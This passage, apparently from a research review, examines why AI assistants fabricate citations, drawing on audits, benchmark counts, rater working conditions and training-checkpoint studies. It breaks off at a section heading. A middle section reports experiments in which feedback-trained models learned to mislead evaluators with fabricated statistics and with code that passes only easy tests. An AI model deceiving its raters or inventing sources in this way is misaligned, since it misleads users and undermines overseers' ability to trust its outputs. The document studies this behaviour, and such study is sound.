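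The author could look up all forty references in under three hours, and would save most of that time by citing only papers already open on the screen. But the author's gain from catching a fake, S in the checking condition, is also small when 98.4% of affected papers come to no harm. Everyone who handles the paper later can assume that the author has checked the references, so no one's role includes checking them, though many people could easily do it.

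The organisers of ACL 2026 had senior committee members check references in accepted papers. Software flagged suspicious references in the final versions, and the committee members looked up each one. According to ACL, they found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers and rejected those papers. Reviewers had already reported many other fakes, which had led to earlier rejections, so some reviewers do check references. But these papers show that expert readers still miss many fakes when their main task is judging the quality of the work.

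Like these reviewers, raters have limited time to judge a finished text, and the reference list is a small part of what they see. But reviewers are unpaid volunteers, whereas a developer can instruct its raters to look references up. Without that instruction, raters would probably leave references unchecked, as reviewers do.

### When the database lists the fake

Each fabricated citation that gets into print makes the next check less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar entries with no real publication behind them have multiplied since 2024. One example is "Distraction-based attack prompts", credited to three authors at ACL 2024. Sakai and colleagues found no such paper in that conference, but Google Scholar has an entry for it and more than one published paper cites it. Researchers who cited it may never have used an assistant. They could have copied the reference from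 a database they had good reason to trust.

A lookup becomes less reliable as more fake references get their own entries. Suppose one in five of the references that a checker doubts is fake, and that real references always turn up in a search. If 10% of the fakes have their own entry, about 2% of the references that turn up are fake. If half of them do, the figure is 11%. The checker can avoid this problem by going to the publisher's website or the contents page of the journal issue, but that adds to the work that led people to skip the check.

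The audits can also miss fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so they would have counted a much-copied phantom reference like Williamson's as real. Bienz and colleagues acknowledge that their software has the same weakness, because it accepts any title that an online catalogue lists. Such audits will miss more fakes as more of them enter the catalogues.

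Chat assistants can also repeat fabricated references from papers in their training data. One fabricated NeurIPS reference, about mapping scenes with depth cameras, had already appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari thinks a language model learned the fake from that preprint and repeated it. The NeurIPS authors could just as well have copied it themselves, but the risk of models repeating fakes remains, because developers train them on the same open archives that the audits examined.

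Bienz and colleagues found a supercomputing paper that cited an article missing from the venue where it had supposedly appeared. An article with the exact title was on ResearchGate, where anyone can create a profile and post papers. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same profile has since added 40 similar articles. A search for the title now finds a document, so a reader has to open it to see that it has bulleted lists instead of paragraphs and that its figures are empty.

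## Tests that ask models for references

Published papers contain only the fake references that their authors failed to remove, so they are a poor guide to how often assistants invent references. Researchers measure that by asking a model for references and looking up every one. Most of these tests turn web search off, so they measure what the model can recall by itself.

### The first counts

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews on subjects typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. The models produced 636 references in total, and 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist.

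The fabrication rate for journal articles fell from 73% to 18% between the two models, but for book chapters it was 70% in both. The chapter figure is rough because the reviews cited only 33 chapters. Still, it fits the thin-data explanation, since a chapter may appear online only in its book's table of contents. GPT-3.5 attached links to 18% of its fabricated references but only 5% of its real ones, so a rater who took links as a sign of care would have favoured the fabricated references.

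*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on 15,000 US federal decisions, a third from each level of court. The questions included who wrote the opinion and which earlier case it cites. On questions with a known answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 88%. Most of these errors, such as naming the wrong judge, are mistakes about real cases rather than fabricated citations.

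In their results, all four models did best on Supreme Court decisions, worse on appeals court decisions and worst on those of the district courts, where most cases begin and end. Three of the models made far fewer errors on the tenth of Supreme Court cases that other decisions cite most heavily. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions. Among appeals courts, however, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

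Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises, such as what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it has never overruled. The models often supplied a year, as the instruction-following explanation predicts. Llama 2 almost always rejected the false premises, but it also rejected true ones, so its rejections were not a useful sign that a premise was false. It often replied that a real case or justice did not exist.

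### Ten models and 69,557 citations

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, mostly the smaller ones in their families, for papers on 101 topics in four fields. Naser told them to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed. These instructions conflict when a model is confident of fewer than eight.

Naser then used software to search three databases for all 69,557 citations and found no match for 42% of them. The unmatched share ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. From one generation to the next, the share fell from 45.3% to 11.4% for OpenAI's small model but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% for Anthropic's.

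These figures depend heavily on what counts as a match. The software gave each citation up to 60 points for the words of the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and a match needed at least 80. If a model gives the right authors and year but leaves off a subtitle that makes up half the title's words, the citation scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 and counts as hallucinated, although a reader could still trace it.

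Of the citations that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. A second model with web search checked 75 citations from this band and classified 71 of them as real. Another 31% of the hallucinated citations scored between 50 and 64, and Naser describes these as corrupted versions of real titles. About 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

If the matching threshold drops to 65 points, the overall unmatched share falls from 42% to about 17%, and the range across models narrows to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 also replaces Haiku 4.5 in last place. The lower threshold is closer to the usual definition of a fabricated citation.

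The many near matches suggest that models often remember only part of a reference. Niimi (2025) checked 100 citations from GPT-4.1 by hand and similarly concluded, in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, that the model's memory of a reference is graded instead of all or nothing.

The ranking has another weakness, because the total seems to include prompts in which Naser supplied a list of candidate papers and asked the model to pick five. When the models had to recall papers themselves, the unmatched share was 55.0% for "seminal" work and 74.1% for "recent" work. Both are well above the 42% average, so other prompts must have lowered it. Each model gave 1,515 responses, of which about 600 were probably picks of five from a list. That would be about 3,000 copied citations per model, out of only 3,555 that GPT-5-mini gave in total, so its 11.4% may reflect copying more than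 memory.

Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, because the models gave no citations in 3,030 responses to a control prompt. But the control prompt told the models not to cite papers, so the result shows only that they followed that instruction. A better control would ask the same question without mentioning sources, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did in his first prompt.

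### Newer models

Maxim Topaz's team followed its audit of medical papers with *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55% contained a fabricated reference. The rate was 35% among the five models released in 2026.

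This is a harder task than listing papers on a topic, because the reference has to fit one sentence. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had been a fake, so there may be no real paper that supports the sentence. The prompt did not mention this, and most models almost never declined. Claude Opus 4.8, the main exception, declined 52.1% of the time, saying it could not supply reliable details. It also had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%.

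When Opus 4.8 did answer, however, 21.3% of its references were fake. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3% of the time, and 13.0% of its references were fake. If Opus 4.8 had mainly declined questions it would have got wrong, its remaining answers should have had a smaller share of fake references, unless it has memorized fewer papers than Sonnet 4.5.

Even when a reference led to a real paper, the list of authors was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and made up the others.

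GPT-5.5 did better when it could choose which papers to cite. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave it the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They ran the test at low and high "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much computation the model does before answering. At low effort, 78.3% of references matched a real work and 12.4% had no possible match. At high effort, 84.8% matched a real work and 6.8% had no possible match. The model received no extra information at high effort, so it was capable of better references than it gave at low effort.

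The newest results come from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which put 500 questions based on Thai court decisions to 33 models and checked every statute section they cited. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. At the other extreme, a small open model from Nvidia invented 53% of the sections it cited.

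Thai statutes are easier to cite than papers because they form a closed list and each act numbers its sections in order, so a guessed section number will usually be real. Models that cite real sections may therefore not recall journal articles equally well. Many of the real sections they cited were also not the ones the court relied on. On a scale where 1 means citing exactly those sections, nearly all the big developers' models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 from memory. Citing a different section is not always an error, but a model that has stopped inventing sources can still be far from reliably picking the right ones.

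| Test | Model | Request | Share with no real source found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | Essay with at least five sources | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | Essay with at least five sources | 18% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Review with at least 20 sources | 20% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Five models from 2026 | One missing reference | 35% |
| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, high effort | 20 references for a paper | 7%, plus 8% uncertain |
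| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | Answer to a legal question | 0% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend, but in the two comparisons that used the same prompts for an older and a newer OpenAI model, the newer model did much better.

Results for the ordinary ChatGPT app are hard to classify because it can search the web. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version on questions from orthopaedic guidelines, and 195 of the 2,736 references ChatGPT gave (7.1%) were fake. In neurocritical care, a much narrower specialty, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of those from xAI's Grok were fake.

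### Familiar subjects and obscure ones

Linardon and colleagues tested whether a topic's familiarity affects how often references are fabricated within one field. GPT-4o wrote two reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other on digital treatments. For depression, which has a very large literature, 4 of 68 references were fake (6%). For binge eating disorder, 17 of 60 were fake (28%), and for body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three, 14 of 48 were fake (29%).

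The fabrication rate rose from 17% in the general review of binge eating to 46% in the specialised one, but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. Each figure comes from one review, so a single bad draft can produce differences like these. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing, because it appears in both kinds of review.

Larger tests also show that models cite familiar literature more reliably. In Naser's data, the share of unmatched references was 26.6% for artificial intelligence, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate research and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent work, some of which will be newer than their training text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that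 references to recent papers were much less accurate than references to popular ones, even with web search on.

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) used real papers to isolate the effect of familiarity. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers, spread as evenly as possible over thirteen bands of citation count, and asked who wrote them. They scored each answer by the share of names that were wrong or missing. This share was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones, and it fell as citations rose for every model in all eight fields.

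They also checked whether a paper's citation count tracks how often it appears in training text, by searching two open collections of such text for each paper's title together with its first author. Papers with four or fewer citations hardly appeared. These papers make up 44% of the 1.92 million from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample.

These results are hard to reconcile with the verification-cost hypothesis. Looking up a paper on body dysmorphic disorder takes about as long as looking up one on depression, so raters who skip one lookup should skip the other, and the same share of fakes should survive. Instead the share varies nearly fivefold. If anything, the hypothesis implies that fewer fakes should survive on obscure subjects, because raters who know that fakes are more common there have more reason to check. Thin training data is a much simpler explanation for the pattern.

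A defender of the hypothesis can reply that famous references take less effort to check than obscure ones, because a rater may recognise a famous work without looking it up. If so, obscure subjects have both thinner data and references that are harder to check, and a simple comparison of famous and obscure subjects cannot separate the two effects.

This reply is right about the most famous works, but it can't explain much of the pattern. Few raters would recognise more than a handful of papers outside their own field. Only about one paper in 800 in Zhong and colleagues' collection has more than 1,024 citations, and an ordinary rater is no more likely to recognise a paper with 100 citations than one with 10. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* found that accuracy rises with citation count even among papers with far fewer citations than GPT-4.1 needs to recite a reference word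 for word. Raters can hardly have caused that rise, since they would not have heard of the papers.

Comparisons between model sizes support the same conclusion. In Naser's test, 33.5% of references from Meta's larger Llama 4 model were unmatched, against 49.4% from the smaller one. Topaz and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and found that the share of references leading to a real paper rose from 0.9% in the smallest to 12.9% in the largest. A developer probably uses much the same raters and instructions for models of the same generation, so the difference is more likely to come from how much each model can store.

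Sparse training data explains why a model lacks the right reference, but not why it gives a wrong one. In Topaz and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 declined half of the requests, while 24 of the 26 models declined fewer than 3%. Those 24 included small models that could recall almost no papers and so had the most reason to decline. Whether a model declines may still depend on the raters used in its training, and tests on base models are a better way to find out.

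### Signs that a reference is invented

Training can teach a model to decline when it would otherwise invent a reference, but only if the model's internal state differs between real and invented references.

Repetition is the simplest sign that a citation is real. Naser ran each prompt three times. Citations that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or more runs. A well-remembered paper comes back in each run because the model gives it a high probability. An invented title is one of thousands of equally plausible combinations, so the next run will probably produce a different one. Agreement between models is a similar sign. Titles given by only one of the ten models were real 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by three or more.

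Both results may look better than they are because Naser supplied lists of real papers, and models choosing from the same list will often choose the same papers. Mobini and colleagues' prompts contained no lists. In their data, about 37% of the references that GPT-5.5 gave at low effort appeared again at high effort. Going by their averages, about 89% of the repeated references were real, but so were about 72% of the others. A user who kept only the repeated references would throw away more than half of the real ones. As models improve, failure to repeat a reference becomes weaker evidence that it is fake.

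Repeated answers can also mislead, because a model could return the same nonexistent article every time if dozens of papers cite it. This still seems rare. When Topaz and colleagues gave models passages that had been published with a fabricated citation, the models hardly ever reproduced that citation and generally made up a new one.

Another approach is to question the model about its own references. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had several models produce 1,000 computer-science titles each, and used a web search to label them real or invented. Of GPT-4's titles, 46.8% were invented. They then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways, without using any outside source. They asked directly whether the paper existed, ten times, and counted how often the model answered yes. They also asked indirectly,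 in three separate sessions, who wrote the paper, and measured how far the lists of names agreed. They took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their stories.

For GPT-4, both the direct and the indirect question scored a random real title above a random invented one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The indirect question worked better than the direct one for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models. The indirect question failed most often on invented titles that were close to a real one. For example, GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it credited the people who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

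Asking a model directly whether a reference exists can give a useful signal even if the model is biased towards yes. ChatGPT assured Steven Schwartz that an invented case was real, and Dahl and colleagues found that models tend to answer yes when someone asks whether a case exists. But if a model answers yes ten times out of ten for real papers and seven times out of ten for invented ones, the number of yes answers separates them perfectly, although a user who asks once about an invented paper will be misled 70% of the time.

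A citation's text can also suggest whether it is real. Naser trained a program to spot unmatched citations from their wording alone, without looking them up. On citations from models left out of its training, it ranked an unmatched citation as more suspicious than a real one about 83% of the time. Unmatched citations had shorter author lists and rarely included "et al.", which a rater could learn to notice in seconds. The result is partly circular, however, because a citation that leaves out authors also loses points in the matching score that decided whether it counted as real.

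Zhong and colleagues found that just before open models began to answer, their internal state already reflected how well known the paper was. When the models could not produce the authors' names, they often still picked the right ones from a list, though guessing is easier with multiple-choice questions.

A model's written reasoning is less useful, because doubts expressed there are a poor guide to which references to look up. Mobini and colleagues scored summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning for signs of caution, such as doubt about whether a paper exists. At high effort, the model used far more of this language and gave better references. But among answers at the same level of effort, those with more cautious reasoning did not have more real references.

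Larger models have a partial signal of whether a reference is real, and until recently they made little use of it. Their training seems to have done little to encourage them to use it, but tests of finished models cannot show whether the raters or the benchmarks were responsible.

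## Experiments on what human evaluators catch

Feedback training can discourage only the errors that raters notice. Several experiments have measured how much people notice when time is short. They used reading questions, computer programs and photographs instead of reference lists, but in each case the evidence was readily available.

### Three minutes for a long passage

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which were which.

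In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

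At least in the reading task, people could find the correct answers, since three to five people working without a time limit had established each one. Evaluators who missed an error in that task lacked time more than ability, which is the situation the verification-cost hypothesis describes.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
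|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the model's training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. Random guessing would make 50% of the judgments wrong. The evaluators did only a little better than chance before the training, and in one version they did worse than chance after it.

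The evaluators made an effort to check the answers. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A correct judgment on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so readers had a financial reason to check, but they could not take more than three minutes.

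Both the original and the trained models made up evidence, but the trained models did it more convincingly. One question asked what redirecting money to open-access journals would do. The trained model defended its answer with what looked like a long quotation naming researchers, years and sums in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues classify the statistics as fabricated, but the evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. A made-up reference could impress an evaluator similarly.

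In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After this training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, an evaluator wrongly accepted the trained model's program although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. The equivalent for citations would be an assistant whose references all exist but don't support its claims.

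### What was wrong with the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the reading experiment's code and found serious faults. The reward model never received the passage, so it could judge only how an argument sounded. The assistant received a passage cut to about a tenth of the average length, and in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough to settle the question. After training, it gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. With this setup, the assistant could learn to be persuasive but not to answer correctly.

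Chandna and colleagues then gave the assistant and the reward model the full passage and switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with around 50% after the original training. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three versions of the experiment and none of the human judging. They also found milder cuts in the programming task, affecting about a third of the problems.

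Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They said that common training software cuts long inputs short, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check long texts either. Their paper had not mentioned this and had presented the set-up as ordinary practice.

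The reply has some merit for obscure references, where the assistant and a rater who doesn't search both have as little information as the models in the faulty experiment. The corrected experiment is a better guide for famous papers, because the assistant can be right about them.

The faults matter for explaining how the persuasive answers came about and for estimating how often ordinary training would produce them, but they don't affect the measurements of what people overlooked. Evaluators who could see the whole passage accepted more than 40% of the original model's wrong answers and at least 65% of the trained models'.

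### Obvious and elusive errors

In November, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* whether training can make errors harder to see even when it doesn't involve anyone's approval. They studied models that answer questions about images, and first measured how hard various errors are for people to spot. They recruited 65 volunteers aged 18 to 60 through social media and asked them whether statements matched images. Five people judged each item, and each had 20 seconds to do so.

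They called an error obvious if at least four of the five judged the item correctly. They called it elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For example, describing a cloudy sky as "clear and cloudless" is an obvious error, while describing a boat as wooden when the picture hardly shows its material is an elusive one. The finished collection has 1,114 items with obvious errors, 715 with elusive errors and 899 with none.

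The team then trained three models by reinforcement learning. The ordinary version rewarded answers that matched a reference answer. A second version also deducted points for wrong answers, in proportion to the share of volunteers who had misjudged the item. Ignoring a scaling factor, the extra penalty for a mistake might be 0.8 points on an item that only one volunteer in five got right, and zero on an item that everyone got right. The training program raised this penalty when the model made too many hard-to-see errors and lowered it when the model made few.

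Finally, ten people judged faulty sentences that one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, had written about images. They judged 100 from each version without knowing which version had written them.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on obvious items | Accuracy on elusive items | Share of its errors that people detected | Average time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.4% | 32.7% | 70.0% | 12.39 s |
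| Trained on correctness | 80.6% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 13.15 s |
| Trained with the extra penalty | 82.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% | 11.84 s |

Ordinary training made the model much more accurate, but people detected a smaller share of the errors that remained. A likely cause is that training removed the easy errors faster. It cut errors by 58% on the obvious items and by 36% on the elusive ones. If the test items were split like the whole collection, elusive items went from 48% of the model's errors to 59%. The other two models also improved more on obvious items. Raters were not fooled into rewarding the remaining errors, because the training used correct answers throughout.

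Claims that are hard for people to check may also be hard for models to get right. This model did much worse on the elusive items even before this training. The same could be true of citations, since working out what a paper found is harder than recalling its title, for both assistants and raters. If fabricated citations become rarer while misused ones persist, that alone won't show that raters caused the difference.

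But the mix of errors can't explain the result for the version with the extra penalty. By the same calculation, elusive items made up 55% of its errors, more than before training, yet people detected more of its errors. The penalty may have changed the kinds of mistakes the model makes when it describes a picture, or the small test may have favored this version by chance. With only 100 sentences per version, the drop from 70% to 60% could be partly luck, but the gap between 60% and 77.2% is harder to explain that way.

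A model can also become safer while its errors become harder to spot. Multiplying each version's overall error rate by the share of errors that people missed gives about 12 undetected errors per 100 answers before training, 9 after ordinary training and 5 with the extra penalty. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different tests, but they suggest that people missed fewer errors after ordinary training, even though each was harder to spot.

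Training models on human approval may make their wrong answers more misleading than training them on correctness does. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, and the wrong answers from those models misled people far less often. Pang and colleagues did not train on approval, so their experiment can't measure the effect of doing so.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

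Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, but *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a good explanation shows the rater checked. Fifty people from Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, compared pairs of AI answers and justified each choice on the next page. In four of each person's comparisons, that page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked.

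The participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One had chosen an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The answer swapped in for it said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had previously shown it with choices between photographs of faces.

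The experiment shows that people can write a confident justification, even one that mentions accuracy, for an answer they had just rejected. A rater's note that an answer is well sourced is therefore weak evidence that anyone looked up the sources. The 91% is not an error rate for feedback data, because developers don't secretly swap raters' answers, and the participants' original choices may have been sound.

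Wu also tested how unreliable choices affect a reward model by reversing some of the choices in its training data. Reversing 10% at random lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs where one answer was most clearly better also did little damage, but reversing the 30% where the answers were closest in quality nearly destroyed what the model had learned.

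Two answers that differ mainly in whether a reference is real look about equally good to a rater who looks nothing up, so a reward model could learn almost nothing about fabrication without this showing in its overall accuracy. When Wu reversed half of all choices at random, which leaves no information in them, the reward model tended to score longer answers higher. That tendency would favor a long list of references whether or not they exist.

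### What raters are told, and how long they get

The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment knew their job was to find errors. Ordinary raters judge many things at once and may not suspect an error. Of the 30 peer reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

The most detailed public instructions for raters date from 2023 and concern Bard, then Google's chatbot. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reports that raters had to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", but did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. Under these rules, raters could check that a cited source existed but could hardly check what it said. One worked example treated a wrong release date for a Michael Jackson film as a minor error, though it was "verifiably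 incorrect".

Some of these raters earned as little as $14 an hour and had deadlines as short as three minutes. A rater with three minutes to check an answer with twenty references would have nine seconds for each, even without reading the answer. Google said that some of the raters were assessing tone and presentation instead of accuracy, and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. That is plausible, since separate teams may well do the checking, but it also means that some of the ratings were not meant to catch fabricated citations.

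Other accounts describe similar pressure. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports that Google's search raters, reassigned to compare chatbot answers, had between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, and that some told reporters they were guessing. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposts an article about a rater whose time limit, which included fact-checking, fell from 30 minutes to 15. A rater could look up five references in 15 minutes but would have little time left for anything else.

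Contractors working on Google's Gemini could once skip questions outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that new instructions told them to stop skipping these questions, rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. The change should harm checks of what a cited source says more than checks of whether it exists, which need no expertise.

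A survey of 160 American data workers, for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found median pay of $15 an hour. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. AWU-CWA is a union that organises such workers, so it has an interest in these findings, but they match what the raters told journalists.

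Raters' working conditions vary between employers. Nieman Lab describes Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist who rates chatbot conversations for the platform Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks and usually for $17 to $20 an hour. A trained reporter with half an hour is much more likely to catch a fake citation than someone with three minutes and no knowledge of the subject.

OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several possible replies. The standard in their guide is "helpful and accurate assistance", according to leaked documents reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). They therefore judge accuracy, but none of the three stages is a separate check of sources. OpenAI's contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using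 AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). A rater who asks a chatbot whether a reference exists may get the same false assurance that Steven Schwartz got about *Varghese*.

### The price of a proper check

A thorough check costs far more than a quick rating. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues, who created an accuracy measure called FActScore, paid people to check model-written biographies fact by fact against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. A rater on $14 an hour who compares two answers in three minutes costs 70 cents. Checking both answers at the FActScore price would cost $8, more than eleven times as much. Wikipedia is also easier to consult than a set of journal articles, some of them behind paywalls.

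Software soon made checking cheaper. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues described SAFE, in which a language model splits an answer into facts and searches Google for each one, at about $0.19 per answer. Its verdicts matched those of FActScore's paid checkers on 72% of some 16,000 facts. The team then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76, so even paid checkers made many mistakes.

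Developers have since begun paying much more for some human judgments. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the industry, companies grew worried that training on ratings made chatbots sound clever without making them reliable. They now pay professionals to write model answers and detailed criteria for judging other answers. On one such project, run by the data company Mercor, each task took several hours. One writer found the company through an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. At that rate, a three-hour task costs at least $135, nearly two hundred times as much as the three-minute rating.

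Part of that money can pay for checking. An expert who puts real references into a model answer has to look them up only once, and a grader can recognise them at almost no cost whenever an assistant cites them. If the assistant cites something else, somebody still has to search for it.

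## Models compared before and after training on feedback

If raters overlook fabricated citations, the effect should be visible in models trained on their choices. Testing this requires asking a model the same questions before and after each stage of its training. Most developers release only the finished assistant, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, also publishes checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Naboulsi's study of November 2026, the most direct test so far, relies mainly on these checkpoints.

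### Nine hundred questions and twelve checkpoints

Naboulsi registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before questioning any model, so that he could not adjust them to fit the results. The 900 questions cover American federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, 100 questions ask for well-known sources, 100 ask for real sources that only 2 to 49 other works cite, and 100 ask for sources that do not exist. He searched four databases for each invented source and discarded any that came close to a real title.

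The twelve checkpoints come from three model families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Both Tülu 3 families are built on Llama 3.1. Each family has four checkpoints, starting with the base model. The second has also trained on example answers. The third has trained further on preferences using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to favour the better answer in each pair without a separate reward model. The fourth is the finished assistant, which in the Tülu 3 families has also trained on problems whose answers a program can check.

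Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, without a search tool. The first prompt was the question alone, and the second added a request for at least two academic citations. The third said that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if any citation in it was fake, and as clean if it cited nothing.

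### How much fabrication rose

Using a statistical model, Naboulsi estimated that fabrication rose from 4.8% of answers for base models to 56.7% for finished assistants on questions about little-known sources. The raw figures for all questions and prompts also rise steeply in every model family. The table gives in brackets the fabrication rate among only those answers that cited something, calculated from his counts.

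| Checkpoint | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9% (44%) | 9% (48%) | 3% (62%) |
| After example answers | 36% (57%) | 29% (42%) | 34% (62%) |
| After preference training | 51% (63%) | 41% (48%) | 49% (64%) |
| Finished assistant | 53% (65%) | 41% (48%) | 49% (63%) |

The base models have low rates of fabricated citations because they seldom cite anything. They gave a citation in 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the finished assistants. When a base model did cite something, the answer contained a fabricated citation about half the time. So models fabricate citations even before training on feedback, as the thin-data explanation predicts.

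In two of the three families, the share in brackets is almost the same for the base model and the finished assistant. The finished 70-billion-parameter model had more chances to include a fake, since it gave more citations per citing answer than its base model (1.65 against 1.27), so its individual citations were probably a little more reliable. Only the smallest family clearly got worse. These comparisons are rough, because the base models may have cited mainly when they knew the source, which would mean the finished assistants were attempting harder questions.

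Post-training mostly made the models more likely to supply a source when the question called for one. It did much less to make the sources real, or to make the models hold back when they had none. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 assistant fabricated less than the 8-billion-parameter one, in line with the size differences Naser and Topaz's team found.

### What happens when the prompt asks for citations

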